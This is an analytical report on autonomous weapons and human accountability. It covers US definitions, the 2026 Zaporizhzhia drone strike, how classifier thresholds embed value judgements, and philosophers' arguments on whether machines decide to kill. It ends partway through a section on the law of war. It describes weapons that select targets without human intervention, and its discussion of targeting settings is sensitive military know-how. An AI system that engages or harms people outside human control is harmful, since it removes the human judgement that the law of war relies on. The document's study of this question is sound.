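# Machines that choose to kill and people who kill with machines: lethal autonomy and the accountability of operators

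## The two questions and the terms they use

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means picking the particular person or object to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Journalists and campaigners often call these weapons "killer robots", but people also use that name for armed machines that a person aims and fires from a distance. As a result, people tend to confuse the worry that a machine will choose whom to harm with the worry that a person will use a machine to do harm, although a rule that deals with one may do nothing about the other.

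A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia illustrates the worry about machines that choose. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times), which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that software on one drone selected a target as it approached, most likely propane tanks of a kind its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three people who were sheltering there. Investigators found a consumer minicomputer that retails from $249 inside two of the drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this computer is not sold in Russia but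 is available through resale markets. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but it is fairly direct, because the module was not encrypted and Ukrainian specialists could read the code that specified what to attack.

The worry about people who kill with machines applies even without such software. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, which means roughly that software did part of the work after a person had selected the target. If the label is accurate, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered these drones.

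### From Asimov's laws to rules for people

The best-known attempt to deal with both worries at once is the set of three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) traces them to the short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

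Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to choose a victim and kill on its own initiative. The exception in the Second Law prevents a person from using a robot to kill, because the robot does not obey an order to harm someone. Asimov could address both worries with a single prohibition because he placed it on the robot, which would have to do the killing whether the idea was its own or a person's.

Asimov's laws also fail here as a guide to real machines. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, pointed out that no robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what instructions mean. The developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, had trained its software to find propane tanks. The software could not have applied a rule against harming people, because it had no means of working out who was sheltering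 behind a wall. The paper's main objection, however, is that Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people, when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots.

The American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods had reached a similar view in 2009. They called the First Law an anachronism, because armed forces were already putting weapons on robots and the debate had moved on to whether an armed robot could be "humane". They added that robots could not reliably recognise humans, perceive their intentions or interpret a scene. That objection has weakened somewhat, now that a cheap computer can pick out objects of a given kind from the air. Their larger complaint, which does not depend on the technology, is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. In law the robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly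 or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore rewrote the First Law to bind people. Under their version, a human may not deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

A group of British academics and practitioners went further in September 2010, at a meeting that two UK research councils had organised. They drafted five principles, of which three bear on killing:

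- Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security".
- "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law as far as is practicable.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

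Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, recalled in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that most of those present had pacifist wishes and wanted robots never to be usable as tools for killing. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group accepted that principles opening with a known falsehood would have little influence. It therefore made an exception for national security but still ruled out robots as weapons in civil society. Bryson has since defended that restriction on the ground that police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. This argument seems to overlook that police may also use lethal force to protect other people, which a machine could do whether or not it has a self.

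If a robot is only a tool, as the principles hold, then it is a mistake to say that a machine chooses its victims, and the question is who sent it. (The next section considers whether selecting a target amounts to a decision.) For people who kill with machines, the principles restrict what designers may build and leave most of the rest to ordinary law. Boden and colleagues conceded that a creative user could probably turn any robot to violent ends, as with any blunt instrument. In war, where most of the killing happens, the exception lifts even the restriction on design. That leaves only the claim that some human is always responsible, which the drafters asserted without argument. The idea of a "responsibility gap", in which harm is done through a machine and no person can fairly take the blame, puts that claim in doubt.

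### Two meanings of "can"

In English, "Can a machine choose to kill?" can mean either "Is a machine able to do so?" or "Is anyone permitted to let it?" The answers can differ for real weapons, but they coincide in Asimov's stories because the engineers build the prohibition into the robot.

The question of ability was partly answered by the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already find, attack and destroy radar emitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But a drone that can act alone is not necessarily allowed to. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, yet an operator must make the final call on whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

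The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons. Just Security interprets the same policy to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both statements can be true because senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

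### Remotely operated, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The most widely used definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The definitions depend much more on what the operator does than on how sophisticated the machine is. "Operator" here means the person who launches, supervises or fires the weapon.

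**Remotely operated.** The directive defines this term only for platforms. A remotely operated platform is a craft or vehicle "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". By extension, a remotely operated weapon is one that a person aims and fires from a distance.

A **semi-autonomous** weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance from the person who launched them, are semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, so are the drones that Ukraine sent against airfields deep inside Russia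 in June 2025. They could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens.

An **autonomous weapon** is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override or stop but which need no further input to attack.

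The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. The Zaporizhzhia drone counts as autonomous because its operators sent it to an area without designating a target and left it to find something that matched a category. If they had designated the tanks at one petrol station, the same aircraft with the same software would arguably have been semi-autonomous.

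Just Security gives a harder example, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander's original selection still covers what they hit.

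The wording is also odd because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what somebody intends it to do. A drone like the Altius seems to satisfy both definitions. In practice the intended use decides the label, since a weapon that the armed forces intend to use only in a semi-autonomous way can skip the senior review. The label therefore depends partly on orders and procedures, which a commander can change much faster than an engineer can change the machine.

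Many writers prefer to describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions, and the Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive. A weapon with a human *in* the loop is semi-autonomous because it attacks only what a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with nobody in a position to intervene.

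The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses these terms differently. It equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous", and places a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area out of the loop, even though a commander could switch it off. It does so because a person is so much less able than the machine to monitor and react that the off switch may make little difference. That is a fair point about supervision, but the Congressional Research Service's usage is clearer for sorting weapons because it separates who selects the target from who could intervene.

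The difference matters for current policy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported on the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes present practice as "a human initiates actions" and envisages a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a shift from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

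### Three rules of the law of war

Anyone who uses a weapon of any type in an armed conflict is subject to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces fight. Three of its rules matter most for target selection.

*Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture).

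*Proportionality* forbids attacking a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

*Precaution in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

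### Four ways a machine comes to kill

Sorting cases by what the operator did is more useful than sorting them by the weapon's label, because the labels do not correspond closely to the moral and legal disputes. A semi-autonomous weapon may strike a person whom the operator has watched for an hour, or one whom software proposed and the operator approved after a glance. Targeting support systems, which propose targets for people to approve or reject, raise the same difficulty although they are not weapons themselves.

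| Case | What the person does | What the machine does | Usual label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct killing | Picks the victim and fires | Carries the force to the target, sometimes steering itself in the last seconds | Remotely operated or semi-autonomous; human in the loop | A drone pilot designates a soldier, and software holds the lock after jamming cuts the radio link |
| Approved killing | Approves or rejects the machine's pick | Proposes a target, and attacks only after approval | Semi-autonomous, or a targeting support system; human in the loop | An Altius drone identifies a possible target and its operator makes the final call |
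| Delegated killing | Sends the machine to attack anything within a set class | Selects the particular target and attacks it | Autonomous; human on or out of the loop | A sentry gun fires at whatever moves inside a set area |
| Unintended killing | Means to attack something else, or nothing at all | Kills someone whom nobody meant to kill | Any | A drone misses its target and hits an apartment building |

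Unlike the other entries in the table, unintended killing is an outcome, and any of the other arrangements can lead to it. The Pentagon's term, "unintended engagement", covers force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of harm to bystanders. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia probably count as both unintended killing and delegation, because operators let software select the target, the software most likely selected propane tanks, and the drone hit people instead. A pilot who flies a drone by hand into the wrong house also kills unintentionally, but without delegation.

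## How a weapon selects a target, and whether that is a decision

People and software each make part of an autonomous weapon's choice of target. Before launch, people decide where the weapon may go and what kind of thing it may hit. The software makes the rest of the choice during the attack. The division varies a lot between weapons, and much of the disagreement over whether a machine "decides" to kill seems to come from considering only the people's part or only the software's.

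### What people set and what the software settles

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that an autonomous weapon strikes when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile", a description of the sort of thing to attack. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

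People choose four main settings for a weapon that finds its targets with a camera: the area it may search, the period in which it may attack, the classes of object it may attack, such as "military truck", and a confidence threshold. The threshold is how closely an object must match a class before the weapon treats it as a target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that includes limits on the type of target among the controls people can place on such a weapon.

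Developers can train a system on thousands of images until it recognises classes such as "river", "military truck" or "person" (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The program derives its own rules for telling a truck from a bus by finding patterns in the data, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. During the flight, this part of the software (the classifier) gives each object in view a score for each class. If the score for a listed class passes the threshold, the weapon attacks.

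The score measures how much an object resembles the training images, which is not quite the same as the chance that it is what it looks like. Defenders can exploit the difference. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

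Once people have fixed the settings, the outcome depends on what happens to be in the area. *Targeting people briefing paper* (2023), from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, quotes the ICRC on this point: "it is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user". The campaign infers that an algorithm, rather than a soldier, decides to use force. That inference seems hasty, because someone has already decided what will count as a target and how sure the weapon must be.

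### Why the threshold is a value judgement

Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 50 military objects and 950 others. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The people who prepare the weapon can set a looser or stricter threshold for selecting a target.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of military objects detected | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other objects that raise a false alarm | 2% | 0.4% |
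| Military objects flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Other objects flagged, out of 950 | 19 | about 4 |
| Share of flagged objects that are wrong | about 30% | about 10% |

At the looser threshold, 19 out of 64 strikes, or about 30%, are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate is only 2%. Non-military objects outnumber military ones by 19 to 1, so even a small share of them is a lot of objects. The stricter threshold reduces the share of wrong strikes to about 10%, but it misses 15 military objects instead of 5.

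Moving from the looser to the stricter threshold spares about 15 non-military objects and lets 10 more military objects go. Nobody can determine whether that is a good trade by measuring the software, because the answer depends on the benefit of hitting a military object, *B*, and the loss from hitting anything else, *L*. The looser threshold yields 45*B* − 19*L* and the stricter one yields 35*B* − 3.8*L*. The looser one is better only if 10*B* is greater than 15.2*L*, which means that *L* must be less than about two-thirds of *B*.

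A commander who prefers the looser threshold is therefore treating a wrong strike as less than two-thirds as bad as a correct strike is good. That might be defensible if the objects hit by mistake are empty sheds in a desert, but it is very hard to defend if they are buses. This calculation is simplified, because attackers may not legally trade civilians for tanks at a fixed rate and real objects differ in value. Still, any threshold implies some judgment about how bad a wrong strike is. If an engineer sets a default and the commander never changes it, the attack follows the engineer's judgment, perhaps without either of them noticing.

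The choice of area can matter even more. Suppose somebody sends the same weapon, at the looser threshold, to a place where only 5 of the 1,000 objects are military. It will flag between 4 and 5 of those, along with about 20 of the other 995, so roughly four strikes in five will be wrong. Even at the stricter threshold, slightly more than half will be. A classifier's accuracy figure is therefore not enough to predict whom the weapon will hit, because that also depends heavily on where a person chooses to send it.

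### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials Kramer interviewed, its onboard computer held images of the terrain, so it could navigate by visual landmarks without a radio link. The computer also held code for the types of target its developers had trained it to recognise, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

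People had therefore fixed the petrol station, the moment of launch and the classes of object. The software had only to pick out an object at the station and steer into it. That is a real choice of target, but a narrow one, among perhaps a handful of tanks and pumps.

The Insider reports that the drone did not reach them because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. It exploded against the wall, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their wounds, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*.

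On this account, nobody selected the three victims. The threshold example does not cover their deaths, because the mistake was in flying and a stricter threshold would not have prevented the crash. A pilot with a video link might have seen the building in time, although pilots also make this kind of mistake.

The worst choice in the sequence was arguably a human one that the drone would have carried out if it had worked perfectly. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations as well as on military recruitment centres. Tanks at an ordinary petrol station are civilian objects unless the enemy is using them for military ends. Somebody included them among the things to attack, and somebody else sent half a dozen drones to a place where the software would find them. (Whether those people committed a crime is a matter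 for the section on legal liability.)

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out several pieces of evidence, of unequal strength, that software selected the target. The drones had no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. This shows little more than that no operator was flying them by radio at the end. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a route programmed in advance.

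The minicomputer is better evidence. Reporters photographed the minicomputers inside two drones that had failed to explode, and the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its Jetson Orin model. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the minicomputer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone that steers by landmarks also needs a computer, so the hardware alone does not show that the software was choosing targets.

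The strongest evidence is the code on the unencrypted module, because it includes a list of target classes, which has no obvious purpose in a drone that only flies to a fixed point. But the public has to rely on the word of Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them for this. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The officials say they examined the module from that attack, but the modules reporters photographed came from other aircraft.

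An earlier find makes the Ukrainian account more credible. Shortly before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that he had seen that arrangement on only one other Russian drone, the V2U, and took it to mean that navigation, target identification and attack would all become autonomous. The officials are therefore unlikely to have invented the explanation after the deaths.

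The code shows what the drone could attack, but its target when it hit the wall can only be inferred. Experts and officials said only that it was "most likely propane tanks". Цензор.НЕТ differs slightly, reporting that the target classes included petrol stations themselves. If the drone was looking for a whole petrol station, the software had almost nothing left to choose, since the operators had already sent it to one. The drone may also have crashed before its software selected a target.

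It therefore seems reasonable to be confident that Russia was flying drones that could select their own targets, fairly confident that this was one of them, and much less sure what it had selected. The ability to select targets was itself new. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still judged that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their signal but could not distinguish targets independently.

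### Other claimed autonomous killings

Reports that an autonomous weapon had killed, or might have killed, predate Zaporizhzhia. The best-known earlier claim comes from the civil war in Libya, where a UN Security Council panel of experts described the retreat from Tripoli in 2020 of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys, and the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

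The passage does not establish that a robot killed somebody on its own initiative, although many people read it as the first report of that. The word "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, can operate autonomously or under manual control, according to KPBS (2021), and the passage does not specify which mode was in use. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously. The manufacturer has reasons to deny this, but the passage is weak evidence even without the denial, because it mostly describes what the weapon could do.

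Two further attacks reported in Ukraine are probably the same event. Press accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike mention that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024. In June 2026, several outlets reported an attack by ten autonomous drones, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) dates to 2024.

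The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to New Scientist at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives the fullest version. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front line near Bakhmut and then switched to what the makers called "Terminator" mode. From then on operators could neither see what the drones saw nor intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

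No video of the attack exists. The later inspection shows that soldiers had died there, but on a busy front something else could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, since he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But that same rule makes the claim awkward for Ukraine, and a Ukrainian officer who had no part in the test insisted that his own unit always keeps an operator involved. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the claim the most concrete confirmation so far, "if true", which is about right. It is better evidence than the Libyan passage because a named person in the industry asserts that these drones killed people in this mode, but it lacks the kind of recovered hardware or code that Ukrainian investigators have from Zaporizhzhia.

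If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the ten drones did little selecting. He described the mode as "Everything it sees will be killed." People chose a strip of ground where they expected to find only enemies and set the software to attack whatever it recognised there. They delegated much more to the software than in Zaporizhzhia, but it had to do much less to distinguish one object from another.

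Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has also said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said no civilians died, and Meduza found no reports of any deaths, so the tests are further examples of autonomous attacks but not documented cases of killing.

### From the landmine to the trained classifier

Weapons that go off without a person's final approval are much older than these drones. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests placing them on a spectrum. At one end he puts the anti-personnel mine, which "decides" when to explode based on a pressure sensor. At the other end he puts human beings and, in theory, machines with human-level intelligence. The table below places four weapons on that spectrum, from the simplest process to the most complex, with the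 Israeli Harpy third.

| Weapon | What people fix | What the weapon settles |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | The place, and the pressure that sets it off | When it explodes and whom it kills |
| Homing missile | The particular target | The path to the target |
| Radar-hunting drone (Harpy) | The area, and radar emitters as the class of target | Which emitter it attacks, and when |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone | The petrol station, the time of launch and the classes of object | Which object at the station it attacks |

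All four are near the mine's end of the range. The Zaporizhzhia drone is the most complex because nobody wrote down what a propane tank looks like, whereas an engineer can state exactly what pressure sets off a mine.

Ranking the weapons by how much people leave open about who will be killed changes the order. The homing missile leaves the least open, because a person has picked the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone comes next, since its operators named the petrol station, followed by the Harpy. The mine leaves the most open, because for as long as it works it will kill anyone heavy enough to set it off, including people nobody had in mind when burying it.

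Complexity and delegation are different things, and people who worry that machines decide who dies may be worried about either. Sparrow remarks that if autonomous weapons are only sophisticated landmines, it may be hard to see what the fuss is about. But his earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007), suggests that even a simple device can raise a moral problem. It argued that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed.

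The same paper shows that engineers have long worked on the middle of the spectrum. It describes a small jet-powered munition, then under development for the US Air Force, that was meant to search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles and to choose among three settings for its own warhead. The design would have left far more to the machine than the Zaporizhzhia drone's operators did nearly two decades later.

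### Sparrow's two senses of autonomy

In a 2007 paper, Sparrow distinguishes two senses in which people may call a weapon autonomous. In the weak sense, the weapon can act "independently of immediate human control". It is typically a fire-and-forget weapon that can determine its own path or pursue its target to a limited extent. Sparrow thought such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

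In the strong sense, which he calls "more robust", the weapon makes its own decisions about what to attack and makes them for reasons. Those reasons respond to internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and the weapon can form and revise its beliefs and learn from experience. People could not reliably predict what it would do, although its behaviour would not be random either. Sparrow ties this sense of autonomy to moral responsibility. If an action really originates in an agent and reflects that agent's own ends, then nobody else can be responsible for it. (He builds an argument against these weapons on that link, which a later section examines.)

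Neither sense fits the Zaporizhzhia drone well. It did more than the weak sense describes, because it could pick an object that no person had designated. Yet it had nothing like values or desires, and investigators reported no evidence that it learned in flight. It served the ends of the people who chose petrol stations as targets.

Sparrow's later paper offers a working definition for the cases in between. A weapon counts as autonomous if people can assign it to identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and if it is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He added the second condition to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles. He wanted to capture weapons whose behaviour people could explain only by taking an "intentional stance",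 talking as if the weapon had reasons of its own.

The drone probably meets this definition, since Sparrow names machine learning as a typical source of the uncertainty. But the intentional stance does little to explain what the drone does. Such a drone would attack a tank because the image scored highly enough as a propane tank. It is hard to explain why the network gave the image that score, and an engineer trying to find out would look at the training images. Talking about what the drone believed or wanted would not help. So a weapon can be unpredictable in the way Sparrow describes without being much closer to having a mind.

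### Robillard's dilemma

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an incoherent idea, that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He thinks it is a mistake to look for such a middle category. In his view a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, and each answer has consequences that the critics do not accept.

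If the weapon is an agent, it can guide itself by reasons, including moral ones, and it is responsible for what it does in the same way as any soldier. It may also have rights or interests. Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, notes that switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight wars for people could then be a serious wrong. Hardly anyone who says that a drone "decided" to attack believes this about it.

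If the weapon is not an agent, the decisions belong to the people who designed, programmed and launched it. They are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, no more puzzling than any other weapon malfunction. Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He compares the weapon to an institution, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of collective decision procedures takes the form of software or of an office building full of workers.

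This argument is persuasive when applied to Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "Machines are making decisions to strike." His wording is understandable, but people who take it literally may stop asking who listed propane tanks as targets and who launched the drones at a city. Kushnikov's phrase, "a preprogrammed tool", makes it clearer that people made those choices.

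One could answer Robillard by denying that agency is all or nothing. A guard dog responds to its surroundings, can learn and can make mistakes, but nobody holds it morally responsible the way they would its owner. Sparrow likewise expected even very advanced machines to fall into a "grey area" between mere mechanisms and full moral agents. Robillard's own wording leaves some room for this, since he writes that if the weapon has autonomy of its own, it bears responsibility in proportion to the degree it possesses. If autonomy has degrees, a weapon might have a little of it, and it is no longer obvious that anyone must choose between his two answers. However, this objection matters mostly for machines not yet among the weapons described here, because a classifier with a list of targets is much less of an agent than a dog is.

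### Selecting without deciding

A more relevant reply is that the drone can select a target even though it is not a moral agent. In a purely functional sense, a device selects when it could act on several things, its own processing determines which one it acts on, and the result would have differed if the things in front of it had been different. A machine that sorts coins by size does this, and the Zaporizhzhia drone could too, if the investigators have read its code correctly. The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the weapon can "select and engage" targets, and it requires only this functional kind of selection.

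The reply is correct, and it resolves much of the verbal dispute. Minaiev and Kushnikov can both be right about the same drone, and governments can regulate weapons that select their own targets without first settling whether machines have minds. But the reply does not refute Robillard, who could accept it and still maintain that only humans decide. He objects to the idea that a weapon makes genuine decisions for which it bears no responsibility, and functional selection is not a genuine decision in his sense.

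The reply does, however, point to a step he skips. Even if the machine did not decide, it does not follow that a person decided to attack that particular object. If an officer tosses a coin to settle which of two bridges to bomb, the officer has decided to bomb one of them and to accept either result. The coin selects the northern bridge, at least in a very thin functional sense, but nobody has decided on it over the southern one. Similarly, the people who send out an autonomous weapon decide on an area, some classes of target and a threshold, but the choice of this truck over that one may be nobody's decision.

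The coin toss also shows why the lack of a human decision about the particular target may matter less than it seems. Nobody thinks the officer escapes blame if the northern bridge was full of refugees, because the officer took responsibility for both outcomes by tossing the coin. So a person can be responsible for a strike without having chosen its particular target, and Robillard appears to be right on this point.

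The comparison weakens when people do not know what outcomes they are accepting. The officer knows that there are two bridges and can look at both. A commander who launches the weapon from the threshold example, knowing its error rates and roughly what is in the area, has accepted that about 19 of 64 strikes will be wrong. That may be a terrible decision, but it is clearly the commander's. A commander who has never seen the error rates, or who sends the weapon somewhere quite unlike the place where engineers tested it, has accepted something that no one could describe beforehand, so "the decisions are human" is a much less informative claim about this commander than about the first. The ICRC (2026) raises a similar concern about weapons whose machine learning lets their functioning change after activation, because users can no longer understand, predict or explain what they do.

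People were killed without anyone picking them as targets long before autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a map square does not choose who dies there. Some experts in Kramer's account argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a guided weapon can check what it is about to hit and a shell cannot. They have a fair point about aim, but a classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, while a shell's misses are more or less random. If the training images led the classifier to confuse a water tank with a fuel tank, every drone with the same software will tend to make the same mistake, and the people who launched them may not learn of it until afterwards.

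*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) combines the two views. It holds that these weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions made by their human programmers, which is close to Robillard's position, but it also objects that they replace human agency in war with "artificial agency". The two claims are consistent only if artificial agency means something like functional selection. The objection is then a moral claim that a person ought to select the target, and it has to be defended without assuming that the machine has made a decision.

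Lawyers argue over a version of the same problem. The ICRC maintains that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. This fits the view that only people decide, but leaves open how specific their decision must be. As SIPRI (2023) explains, a common reading of the law rules out any autonomous weapon that its users cannot direct at a "specific military objective", and experts disagree about what "specific" means for a weapon that works from a target profile. Some hold that a class of targets is specific enough. In that case, a person who tells a weapon to attack tanks in a given valley has made the decision the law requires. Others hold that the objective must be one particular target, which would mean that nobody has made that decision when the weapon picks the tank.

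## Whether a machine can respect the legal limits on killing

However specific the human decision has to be, the attack that follows must be lawful. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind the people who use a weapon, so those people need to know whether they can rely on a machine to do what the rules require after they launch it. Doing so requires perception of what is physically there (a man, a rifle, a raised hand) and judgement about what it means and how much it matters. Better sensors and more training data will probably keep improving perception, but it is much less clear that they will improve judgement.

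### What compliance requires

Distinction is easiest when the target is something that only armed forces own. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, thought it relatively feasible to build machines that identify tanks or submarines, but expected that telling whether a person is a combatant would remain very difficult for some time. Part of the difficulty is that a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses legal protection for as long as that lasts, and may look no different from before. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A sharper camera would sometimes settle the question, but the answer often depends on what has been happening in that street and how other people are behaving. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward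 Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that machines cannot understand such subtle signs of intention.

One Red Cross objection applies even where there are no civilians. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser there, worries in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that autonomous weapons will not be able to distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, because they do not understand contextual signals as a human does. This is a serious problem for any weapon that works from a target profile, because soldiers who surrender keep the same uniform and so still match the profile after the law has begun to protect them. Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but this would help much less with somebody lying still, who may be wounded, sheltering or taking aim.

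In judging proportionality, a machine might forecast civilian harm well, for example by counting the people in a courtyard. But the military advantage of destroying a truck may depend on whether a brigade plans to attack along the same road that night, which a drone's camera cannot see. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that AI relies on preset metrics, whereas people reason about the context.

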